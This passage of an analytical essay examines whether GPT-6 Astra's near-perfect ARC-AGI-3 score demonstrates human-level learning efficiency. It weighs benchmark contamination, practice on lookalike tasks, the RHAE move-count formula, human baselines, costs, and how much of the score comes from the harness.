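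A model that had practised this way might never have seen the puzzle in which light-blue diamonds surround red line segments, but it might have drawn squares around segments, diamonds around single cells, and frames whose size depended on the length of a line. The puzzle's rule would then be a small recombination of familiar ones, and solving it would be closer to what Chollet called local generalisation than to acquiring a new skill. In the developer-aware version of his formula, the task's generalisation difficulty would fall towards zero, and the credit for solving it would fall too.

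Keeping the test tasks private stops developers from training a model on them, but does much less to stop them from training it on similar tasks. The hidden grid puzzles have the same format as the public ones and draw on the same Core Knowledge ideas, so the public puzzles are good templates for generating tasks that resemble the hidden ones.

This was a smaller problem when language models could handle only tasks very close to their training data. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat further from that data, so the practice tasks don't have to match the test tasks as closely. Chollet and colleagues regard that ability as real progress, but it also made their test easier to prepare for.

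### Leaks and the public–private gap

Protection against leaks depends largely on agreements with the companies. ARC Prize requires those whose models it tests to agree not to retain the tasks. It also keeps web search switched off, since a search query could put a hidden task on the internet. If it finds that someone has targeted the hidden sets, it can remove the score, announce the removal, and bar the company from future tests.

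Before testing GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, the Foundation had already sent them to OpenAI's servers to test earlier models, beginning with GPT-5.4 at the launch in March 2026. OpenAI may not have kept the games, but outsiders have only the agreement as assurance.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so a model that has memorised them should score noticeably higher on those. If the gap narrows over the years, the semi-private tasks may be leaking as well.

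The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq, a company that builds problem-solving software around other firms' models, found many of those models significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. The article gives contamination as the likely cause. But part of the gap may arise because the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are easier than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize treats a difference of up to 10 percentage points as normal for ARC-AGI-1 and up to 3 for ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are closer in difficulty. When ARC Prize tested the preview of OpenAI's o3, the model scored 82.8% on the public evaluation puzzles and 75.7% on the semi-private ones. With more computing power, it scored 91.5% and 87.5%. These gaps of 7 and 4 points are consistent with the difference in difficulty.

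Comparing a model's scores on public and hidden puzzles can't detect heavy practice, which would raise both scores. The comparison also stops being informative near the top of the scale, because a model that scores 98.5% on hidden puzzles can score at most 1.5 points higher on public ones, even if it has memorised them.

### Signs of practice on the grid puzzles

The best-known evidence that a model had learned about ARC in training comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. People see the puzzles as coloured squares, but a language model receives each grid as rows of digits, which don't indicate the colours they stand for. During the Foundation's tests, Gemini nevertheless wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

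Those are the colours ARC uses for 3 and 6. The Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. A lucky guess is unlikely, since two different colours picked at random from ARC's palette of ten would both be right only once in 90 tries. The code isn't a general convention either. In the standard codes for coloured text on computer terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Gemini evidently recognised the format and associated it with the right colours.

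Recognizing a task as an ARC puzzle might in itself help a model solve it, because the model can then try the kinds of rules common in ARC, such as symmetry or falling objects, before less common ones.

A model could have picked up the colour code from an ordinary copy of the web, because the public puzzles had been online since 2019, along with other people's programs for displaying and solving them. The code therefore doesn't show that Google generated practice puzzles or that a hidden puzzle leaked. ARC Prize concluded that overfitting, meaning preparation that improves the score more than the underlying ability, was helping models on both grid versions. It couldn't tell whether companies had done this deliberately or how much it helped. The conclusion is plausible, but the colour code is evidence only of exposure to ARC material.

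OpenAI's training of o3 is better documented. The company told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 puzzles, but gave no further details. This was legitimate, because the Foundation publishes those puzzles so that developers can teach their systems the format and the basic ideas behind it, and the test used different ones. Three hundred puzzles is also far fewer than the millions that a generating cycle could supply. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without that training, so it was unknown how much of the score depended on those puzzles.

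Comparing the public release of o3 with the earlier preview can't show how much the preview's ARC training raised its score. The public release scored 53%, while the cheaper run of the preview scored 75.7%. OpenAI said it had not trained the public release directly on ARC-AGI, although ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely. But the release also had less computing power available for each answer, could process images, and had been trained further for use as a chat product. Any of these changes could have affected the score, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects.

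The 2025 competition gives clearer evidence about generated tasks, because the entries ran offline on fully private puzzles. NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. According to Chollet and colleagues, the team relied heavily on synthetic data (computer-generated practice material) and built on the test-time training in the previous year's ARChitects entry. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the result, so practice on generated puzzles probably does help with hidden ones. How much it helps is less clear, because the test-time training also contributed. Even with this practice, NVARC left about three quarters of the puzzles unsolved.

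One year later the winning entry solved 91.25% of the private tasks. Faisal notes that all the 2026 winners published their solutions, so other researchers can examine how they work. Some puzzles can be solved without practice on other puzzles. A very small network solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set by training only on the puzzle it was attempting.

### How the games try to restore novelty

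The Foundation made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones because it learned from the grid puzzles that practice on public tasks prepares a model for similar hidden tasks. The public games serve as a demonstration rather than a training set, and they leave out many of the hidden games' mechanics. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one. The designers publish only a four-character code for each game because its working title might give away the goal.

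ARC Prize reports that a milestone prize winner in the 2026 games contest found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden-game leaderboard.

It is less clear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize's testing policy now says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. This disagreement matters because comparing public and hidden scores is informative only if we know which should be higher. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness. The lower semi-private score fits the description in *ARC-AGI-3*, but some prior exposure to the public games could also explain it. The difference of 5.5 points across 25 games amounts to little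 more than one game, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

The designers also required every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the test. To compare games within the test, they looked at the programs that solve them. They treated two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined. For example, two games that each take a 1,000-line program would pass if the joint program needed 1,700 lines, but probably be too similar if it needed 1,000 or fewer.

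This threshold is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one separately, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for the more complicated game. If one game needs 1,000 lines and another needs 400, all of which already appear in the longer program, the second game adds nothing new. The pair still passes, because the joint program needs 1,000 lines and half the combined length is only 700. If the separate programs are as short as possible, the rule excludes only near-duplicates. Real programs are somewhat longer than necessary, so in practice the rule may exclude a few more games, but two games can pass and still test much the same skill.

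How closely a test game resembles ordinary video games is a matter of judgement. Anyone who has played *Pac-Man* would find parts of tu93, the maze with patrols, familiar. The designers also can't compare their games with whatever a company may have generated in private.

A company could generate such games much as it could generate grid puzzles. Checking whether a model had solved them would be easy, since a game registers when the player completes a level. Inventing good games is harder, and the Foundation's designers found that ideas often took more effort than programming. But language models have become much better at this kind of work, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model's ability to create a game directly from a prompt. Developers also had more than a year to study the format before Astra's score, because the Foundation released three preview games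 in July 2025.

The Foundation anticipated such preparation. It calls training on many lookalike games "domain-specific overfitting" and intends to discount the resulting gains as far as it can. This is easiest when the preparation is in the harness, because the Foundation can read the harness's code but not a company's training data. For its official leaderboard, the Foundation therefore relies on general-purpose commercial models being less specialised than competition entries. To qualify, a company must normally earn more than $10 million a month from selling access to its models, on the theory that paying customers will punish a developer who optimises for a test at the expense of everything else. The Decoder describes an opposing pressure, that companies will optimise for benchmarks because the scores are useful in marketing. Both pressures are probably real. OpenAI put Astra's ARC-AGI-3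 score near the top of its announcement, alongside results in mathematics and cybersecurity.

A program designed for this one kind of test can score high even when the games are unusual and hidden. Tufa Labs, for example, won the 2026 games contest with 72.56% on games that the Foundation never sends to the big AI companies.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has the highest scores on the games, so its training matters most here. In a footnote to the launch announcement, OpenAI states that it changed two harness settings for Astra's run and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This statement is about the software around the model, so it doesn't establish whether Astra had practised on similar games.

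OpenAI's July post on GPT-5.6 doesn't cover training on ARC-like games, so it doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI wrote that the model's low score had puzzled its staff, and attributed the score mainly to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The staff's puzzlement is at least mild evidence that GPT-5.6 hadn't practiced heavily on such games, since a developer who had given a model that practice would have expected it to do well. The post also shows that OpenAI was studying the test closely five weeks before it released Astra.

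To show that GPT-5.6 could play games, the company cited the model's successes at *Pokémon FireRed* and *Slay the Spire*, and a randomised challenge it had beaten in *Slay the Spire 2*. The sequel came out after the model's training data ended, so it could not have leaked into that data. The game could still have been familiar to the model, because a sequel normally keeps many of the original's rules, and people had written about the original online for years.

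The Foundation's report on Astra has no information about the model's training, and the Foundation's testing policy doesn't require companies to disclose any. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that little is known about how the system works. He was impressed by the result but thought the key question was how robust the ability would prove.

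The notes Astra kept during the games offer some indirect evidence that it was not replaying memorised solutions. ARC Prize published excerpts in which the model invented a shorthand for a particular game, recording the rotation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and the position of each control. A model replaying a memorised solution would not need this shorthand. The excerpts also contain nothing like Gemini's colour code. Heavy practice is harder to rule out, because it would teach a model what to write down about an unfamiliar game.

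Astra also improved on tasks that have little to do with puzzle games. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6. On Terminal-Bench Science it scored 64.6%, compared with 22.4%. Practice on ARC-like games is unlikely to explain these gains, so at least part of the improvement was probably general. How much this general improvement raised Astra's scores on the games is unknown.

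For one of its cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench, OpenAI ran the kind of check that would help. The test measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the older flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, while GPT-5.6 fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent flaws may simply have been harder, so the drop doesn't measure contamination directly, but it does show that a perfect score can be a poor guide to performance on new material.

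ARC games written after a model's training had finished would provide a similar check. If Astra did equally well on them, leaks and near copies would no longer be serious explanations for its score. Practice on similar games would still be a serious explanation, unless the new games were also of a different kind from anything the model had trained on.

### People have practised too

People also bring experience to the test. The Foundation didn't select its testers for skill at puzzles, but it didn't exclude people who had played video games for years. An experienced player will press the arrow keys first, suspect that a moving block is dangerous and expect each level to build on the last. Nobody adjusts the human baseline for this experience. If earlier practice disqualified a score, it would disqualify the human scores too.

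That is a good reason not to read the premise too strictly. No adult could meet a requirement to have no relevant experience, since much of education consists of solving many problems so that later ones are easier. Chollet's formula doesn't impose this requirement. It gives a lower score when the same skill took more experience to acquire, but it doesn't treat experience as cheating.

The comparison is weaker on the amount of practice and how closely it matches the test. A person working eight hours every day, at five minutes per puzzle, would need about 28 years to get through a million ARC-AGI-2-style puzzles. No human tester had prepared like that. It is unknown whether any commercial model has, but the procedure in the technical paper makes it possible. The Foundation's standard is a person who arrives at the testing centre having never heard of ARC-AGI-3. An equivalent model would have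 read about and played plenty of ordinary games, but not thousands of imitations of the ones in ARC-AGI-3.

What the model learned from practice also matters. If practising on a million grid puzzles made it faster at learning all sorts of unfamiliar things, that practice would be no reason to discount its score. If the practice helped only with grid puzzles, the score would be weak evidence of AGI. One way to find out is to test the model on a different kind of task. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the semi-private games. That gap overstates how narrow its skill was, because the games also require exploration and the harness kept discarding its reasoning. With the reasoning retained and older material summarised instead of deleted, it scored 38.3% on the public games. That is still far below its score on the puzzles, so much of its skill at grid puzzles didn't carry over to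 the games.

The games were probably new to Astra in the sense that it had not seen those particular games. The argument for AGI also requires that Astra still had much to learn when each game began. An observer who sees Astra finish a game in very few moves, but doesn't know what it practised on, can't tell whether it learned the game quickly or already knew most of what it needed.

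## How learning efficiency is measured, and what the measure leaves out

The Foundation counts a model's moves to measure how efficiently it learns a game. The argument's second premise, that the model learned the tasks as efficiently as people do, therefore depends on what a move count measures.

A player in ARC-AGI-3 uses some moves to find out what the keys do and what the goal is, and the rest to carry out a plan. The score counts both kinds of move together. Each new observation requires a move, so the number of moves limits how much the player can have seen.

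*ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that learners also use time and computing power and take risks, and calls it an "opinionated decision" to use the number of moves to represent all of these. Fewer moves usually mean fewer chances to lose a life or waste energy in the game, so the count reflects risk fairly well. Moves can also be counted in the same way for people and machines, while a common unit for their thinking would be hard to find.

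Reasoning steps, calls to software tools and retries inside the model don't count as moves, because they leave the game unchanged. If a model writes a hundred pages of reasoning before it presses a key, the Foundation still records one move.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can do between moves. Its software has the model write a program that predicts the next screen, and tests that program against every move made so far. The model can then search for routes inside the program and play only the one it chooses. With this software, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished all 25 public games using 57% as many total moves as the human baseline.

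In one level of a game called ls20, Zeng and colleagues took the search tool away from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its program still predicted all 252 moves recorded up to that point, but the model had to plan its route by hand and used 233 moves, compared with 65 when it had the tool. It apparently knew the rules about equally well in both cases, so most of the difference came from planning. A low move count can therefore reflect extra computing as well as fast learning.

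### The scoring formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level that the model finishes, the technical paper gives this formula, where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the model took:

level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and h ÷ a]²

Suppose the baseline for a level is 40 moves. A model that also takes 40 moves scores 100%. If it takes 50, it scores (40 ÷ 50)² = 64%, and if it takes 80, it scores 25%. Without the squaring, 80 moves would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous for a model that needed twice as many moves as a person. A model scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

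Each game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number so that later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has 1/21 of the weight and the last has 6/21. Unfinished games have a second cap. A model that completes only the first four of six levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 21, or about 48%, however efficiently it played them. The final score is the plain average over all games.

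The Foundation's documents are inconsistent about the maximum score for a single level. The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, so the maximum is 1.15², or about 132%. The paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give it as 115%. If a model reaches the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the last, it scores 89% for the game with the 115% maximum and 100% with the 132% maximum.

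Under either version, a model can be slower than the human baseline on some levels and still score 100%. If it takes twice the baseline on the first level and reaches the cap on the other five, its weighted average comes out above 100%, and the Foundation reduces it to 100%.

To save money, the Foundation also stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level, which keeps it from going on to later levels. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible because a level finished that late would earn at most 4%, but this leaves out the points the model could have earned on later levels. For example, a model might need six times the baseline on the second of six levels and match the baseline on all the others. It would score about 91% for the game without the limit and about 5% with it. A low score can therefore come from a model that is slow to grasp one idea and quick with the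 rest.

### Which people set the baseline

Accounts of the human baseline differ because the Foundation changed it. At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. The Foundation later switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains the changes. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest possible moves, and players were penalized heavily for that bad luck when the baseline came from a very strong run. The old cap also meant that someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

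The Foundation takes the median only over players who finished the level, using the slower of the middle two if an even number finished. In the public game bp35, only two of 14 players finished the ninth and last level, so the slower of those two sets the baseline. Both were presumably better at the game than most of the others. On the late levels, which carry the most weight, the baseline can therefore reflect much better play than an average member of the public would manage.

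### What "humans solve 100%" means

During the 2025 preview of the games, ARC Prize collected runs from people playing online. Someone might have played anonymously before logging in, so ARC Prize couldn't be sure these were first attempts and didn't use them for scoring. For the baseline, it brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco.

The technical paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's account of the human study gives 458. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and a typical participant tried about nine games. Participants received the same short prompt as the models and a list of the available actions. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the current level. Testers asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

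About ten people attempted each game. As with ARC-AGI-2, "humans solve 100%" means that at least two people completed each game, not that any one person completed them all.

The full results the Foundation has released for the 25 public games show the difference. People attempted these games 342 times and completed them 145 times, or 42% of the time. All ten people who tried the easiest game, r11l, completed it, but only two of the 12 who tried sp80 did.

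An average tester would therefore score far below 100% on the Foundation's own scale. In the six-level game ft09, four of the ten players finished. Of the other six, one completed three levels, two completed two, one completed one, and two completed none. Given the cap on unfinished games, the ten players' average score could not have exceeded about 46%, even if they had all been very efficient on the levels they completed.

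These figures probably understate what people can do, because more would likely have finished with more time and a larger reward. Half of the failed attempts that ended within 20 minutes lasted less than five, which suggests that many people gave up early. A participant who gave up lost only a $5 bonus. Some rushed through the games in search of easy ones, but the Foundation excluded those sessions. The Foundation has released full results only for the public games, so the success rate on the hidden ones may be different.

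### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's move counts for a run at the model's highest reasoning setting. That run scored 98.6% on the semi-private games, while the model's near-perfect score came from a separate run at a lower setting. In the highest-setting run, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. It used 51.7% fewer per level on average, which would be about 19 moves on a level with a baseline of 40.

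A model earns the maximum score for a level once it uses about 13% fewer moves than the baseline, or about 7% fewer if the cap applies after the squaring. Astra's average is well past both thresholds, so its score understates how far it outperformed the baseline.

Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, and that even a model able to finish a game might need much more exploration than a person. It now says this is still true of brute-force programs. Frontier models, however, show an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do.

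If that pattern holds, counting moves adds less than the designers hoped. The count still helps identify brute force, but the best models' scores would depend mostly on how many levels they finish.

Comparing Astra's move counts with the fewest moves needed by a player who already knew the rules could show how much it had to explore. The Foundation estimated this minimum for its human data. The difference between the minimum and the best first-time human run is roughly the number of moves it takes to find out how the game works. ARC Prize's report on Astra compares the model only with the human baseline. If Astra came close to the minimum on levels that introduced new mechanics, it may have recognised much of what it met. If it used noticeably more moves on those levels than on ones that reused old mechanics, that would suggest it was learning during play.

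### Money and computing

The score excludes the cost of running a model, which the ARC Prize Foundation plots on a separate axis of its leaderboard. A model that costs $1 million to run can therefore get the same score as one that costs $100.

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize uses a fee of $115 per session for human participants, or $12.78 per attempt over nine games. By that measure, Astra cost about 27 times as much as a person.

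That comparison slightly understates the human cost per completed game, because the fee also paid for failed attempts. If the 42% success rate on the public games also applied to the hidden ones, each game completed by a person would cost about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus. Astra would then cost roughly ten times as much as a person per completed game.

| What is priced | Cost per game |
|---|---|
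| Astra's best run | $342 |
| The same run at GPT-5.6's token prices | $137 |
| A person, per completed game (estimate) | $35 |
| A person, per attempted game | $12.78 |
| Electricity equal to the energy a person's brain uses | $0.00067 |

ARC Prize regards the brain's energy use as a closer match for what a model consumes. It assumes that a brain runs on 20 watts and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, which gives less than a tenth of a cent per game. On that basis, Astra cost about half a million times as much. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI's price has to help pay for chips, buildings and staff, and may include a profit, while the human figure leaves out even food.

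Prices also change for reasons unrelated to efficiency. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much for Astra's text as for GPT-5.6's. At the older model's prices, the same run would have cost about $7,500, with the same moves and computing. Dollar cost is therefore only a rough guide to how much computing a model used.

Astra scored higher and cost less to run at its highest reasoning setting (98.6%, $17,332) than with reasoning set to "none" (96.7%, $23,457). Both runs used the Provider Adapter harness. Longer reasoning may have lowered the total cost by reducing the number of moves, since the model has to process another screen for each move.

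### Whether moves measure learning

In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues used "action efficiency" and "learning efficiency" as synonyms. Chollet's 2019 formula doesn't support this. It divides a task's generalisation difficulty by the learner's priors plus its experience, and a move count corresponds to only part of that.

The formula also leaves out computing. In 2019 Chollet mentioned computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added, but his definition covers only how well a system uses information. By that definition, spending $342 on a game does not make Astra less efficient, even though the cost for a person is $12.78.

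Moves are the closest match to Chollet's term for experience, but a loose one, because he counted only new and relevant information. A player might spend twenty moves walking down an empty corridor and learn nothing, then learn a whole rule from a single step into a trap. The Foundation's score counts the corridor twenty times as heavily as the step.

The score has no terms for priors or generalisation difficulty, so it relies on the Core Knowledge restriction and on keeping test games secret to control them. If those controls fail, a player can get a perfect efficiency score without learning anything. The Foundation demonstrated this with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. Chollet's formula gives this program a score of zero, as it does a lookup table.

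A player's learning efficiency depends heavily on what the player already knows. Suppose a person starts a game with priors of 0.3 and needs experience of 0.4, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The person's efficiency is 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.71. A model needs only 0.2 of experience, but its training has given it priors of 0.8 and lowered the generalisation difficulty to 0.1. Its efficiency is 0.1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.1, so the person is about seven times as efficient despite needing twice the experience. If the model had started with the person's priors and faced the same difficulty, its efficiency would have been 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.0, higher than the person's, but a move count can't distinguish this case from the one where the model had higher priors and faced less difficulty.

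Still, there is a good case that matching humans in number of moves is enough. Chollet's formula counts only knowledge that helps with the task, so the history and chemistry in a language model's training data hardly matter in a game of coloured blocks. Nobody adjusts for the human players' earlier experience either. When people call a new colleague a fast learner, they mean that she picks up the job quickly, and they don't adjust for her schooling. The Foundation's definition of AGI, which requires learning "as efficiently as a human can", can be read in the same way. On this reading, Astra passed easily against a baseline set by people who had finished each level.

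The case against relies on Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, because nobody can measure priors precisely, and said that AI systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra meets that condition, because the company hasn't disclosed how much the model practised on similar games.

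The second case is stronger if the question is whether Astra meets Chollet's criterion. His formula has priors in the denominator, so a result that doesn't measure them can't establish the ratio. Astra did need less experience during play than the people who set the baseline, and that experience is the part of the criterion an observer can count. This is still a substantial finding, because earlier models mostly failed to finish the games.

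Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, point out that RHAE doesn't identify what a player learned or which beliefs it revised. Finding that out would take a different kind of test, and they propose changing a task and observing how the player responds. A player that has learned the rule should cope about as well as before if only the colours and layout change, and should adapt its behaviour if the rule changes.

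The same method could be used within a game. In a maze with patrols, for example, the designers could have the patrols follow one pattern for three levels and then reverse it. A player that revises its beliefs should change its predictions about the patrols while keeping what it knows about walls and keys. Kim and Kim would also fix the amount of computing in advance, so that trying many more guesses isn't mistaken for learning from a mistake. They concede that it can be hard to change one feature of a task without affecting others. Such a test wouldn't measure priors directly either, but earlier practice would help less if the new pattern were rare in ordinary games.

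## Whether the score belongs to the model or to the software around it

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, were the same both times. Changing the software around the model added 37 points, so the argument's third premise, that the score belongs to the model, isn't obviously true.

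### What the model gets to remember

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software has to supply any information about earlier moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the model gives one action per reply. A plan of ten moves therefore takes ten requests, and at the tenth the model has only the information about the first nine that the software has carried over.

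OpenAI described in July 2026 how the Foundation's harness handled this. Each turn went roughly as follows:

1. The model receives the current screen as text, along with a record of earlier screens and moves and the short notes it wrote with them.
2. It reasons in private, sometimes at length, and replies with an action and perhaps a note.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the move, the note and the new screen to the record. It discards the private reasoning.
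4. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

A screen has 4,096 cells and each takes at least one character, so the record can hold at most 42 screens. Games can last much longer. ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of the game wa30.

Suppose on move 15 a model works out that a patrol turns round every six moves, but writes only "avoid the patrol" in its notes. On move 16 it still has the screens that revealed the pattern but not its reasoning, so it has to work out the pattern again. By move 100 it has lost those screens too. If it had written "patrol turns every 6 moves", it would still have the rule. A score in the Standard harness therefore depends partly on how well a model chooses what to write down for later.

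Astra's shorthand was more precise and contained more information than the shorthand ARC Prize had seen other models invent. One of its notes reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes, in order, to mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. Another gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and the direction the player is facing, and records that the player is carrying nothing.

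The Provider Adapter harness uses two memory features that the model's maker built. The first preserves the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, so that the model can use it in later moves. The second, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long. The July harness would have deleted the oldest part of the conversation instead.

Neither feature gives the model information about the games or lets it run programs. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes a harness as a set of tools, which could suggest that Astra had extra puzzle-solving software. ARC Prize leaves code execution and other tools off by default and says it will declare any exception. Its account of the adapter mentions only the memory features.

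### The same models in both harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies. The percentages are scores on the semi-private games, and the dollar figures are the cost of each run.

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
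| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Across reasoning settings, scores varied by only about three points with the adapter, compared with 45 points in the Standard harness. The Standard runs also cost more at every setting. When Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) with the adapter. That fits OpenAI's observation that a model without its earlier reasoning has to interpret the game again on every turn.

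The bottom row suggests that lost reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning set to "none", there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that gain probably came from how the adapter handles old screens and notes. ARC Prize's comparison changes this handling and the preservation of reasoning together, so it can't separate their effects.

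Oddly, Astra also did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average several, so chance may have played a part. Or a model that can't reason in private may put more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

Later models show the same kind of gap:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
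|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

The Standard figures for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize confirms the higher figures in its results list, where it gives one score per model without identifying the harness used. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, which presumably comes from the adapter because it is far above the model's Standard score.

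The choice of harness even changes which model scores best. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by about 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by about two in the results list. The adapter scores are all so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the models, while the Standard scores span more than 30 points.

In the Standard harness, Astra beat GPT-5.6 by 55 points. Both models ran in the same software, so nearly all of that difference must come from the models. TNW's headline on its Astra article, which claimed that OpenAI's number came from a harness, not the model, therefore goes too far. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 memory features like those in the adapter, it scored only 38.3% on the public games. The features helped both models a great deal, but GPT-5.6 remained far below Astra. It makes little sense to credit 62.7 points to Astra and the other 37 to the adapter, because the adapter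 can't play a game without a model.

### The five revised metrics

TNW also reported that OpenAI revised five metrics in its own announcement after the launch, none of them ARC Prize's scores. Forlini compared archived copies and found changes in results for hallucination (how often a model makes things up), cybersecurity, mathematics, coding and healthcare. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. For one cybersecurity test, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it was looking into reversing the change because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

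OpenAI gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft it sent to journalists and 99.99% on the published page. It told Forlini that such adjustments are normal. Most of the change probably came from a switch between settings, since ARC Prize's table lists Astra at 98.6% on "max" and 99.9% on "high", and OpenAI says in its announcement that it reports the best score at any setting. Picking the best of several runs makes a model look slightly better, in this case by less than two points, since Astra's six adapter runs averaged 98.3%.

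### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI published its experiment five days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the record in July 2026. It ran GPT-5.6 on the public games, first with the Foundation's harness and then with retained reasoning and compaction turned on, as they are in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

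OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 now spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. It still scored well below most people who finish the games, and below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

Although OpenAI had an interest in a better score, the two settings were already part of its products and the effect was large. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's new score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but this doesn't establish which model was better, because OpenAI's figure comes from the public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 had scored almost twice as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones in the same harness.

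People also disputed whether the official comparison was fair to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the main question was whether ARC Prize had connected to GPT-5.6 through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, a harness meant to treat all companies alike gave their models different amounts of help.

In response, Chollet ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He acknowledged that these settings will differ between companies, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

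Chollet's distinction is a sensible way to test the third premise. If a harness contains knowledge about the games, some of the score belongs to the people who wrote the harness. A general memory feature contains no such knowledge, so the model remembers about a game only what it observed or worked out itself. By this standard, Astra's 99.9% belongs to the model.

### Harnesses that supply a method

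Other harnesses do much more than store memories. Nvidia built an agent called AVO around Claude Opus 5 and ran it on the public games, where TNW reports that it cleared every level. The model alone had scored about 30%, but on the semi-private games, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure what Nvidia's software added.

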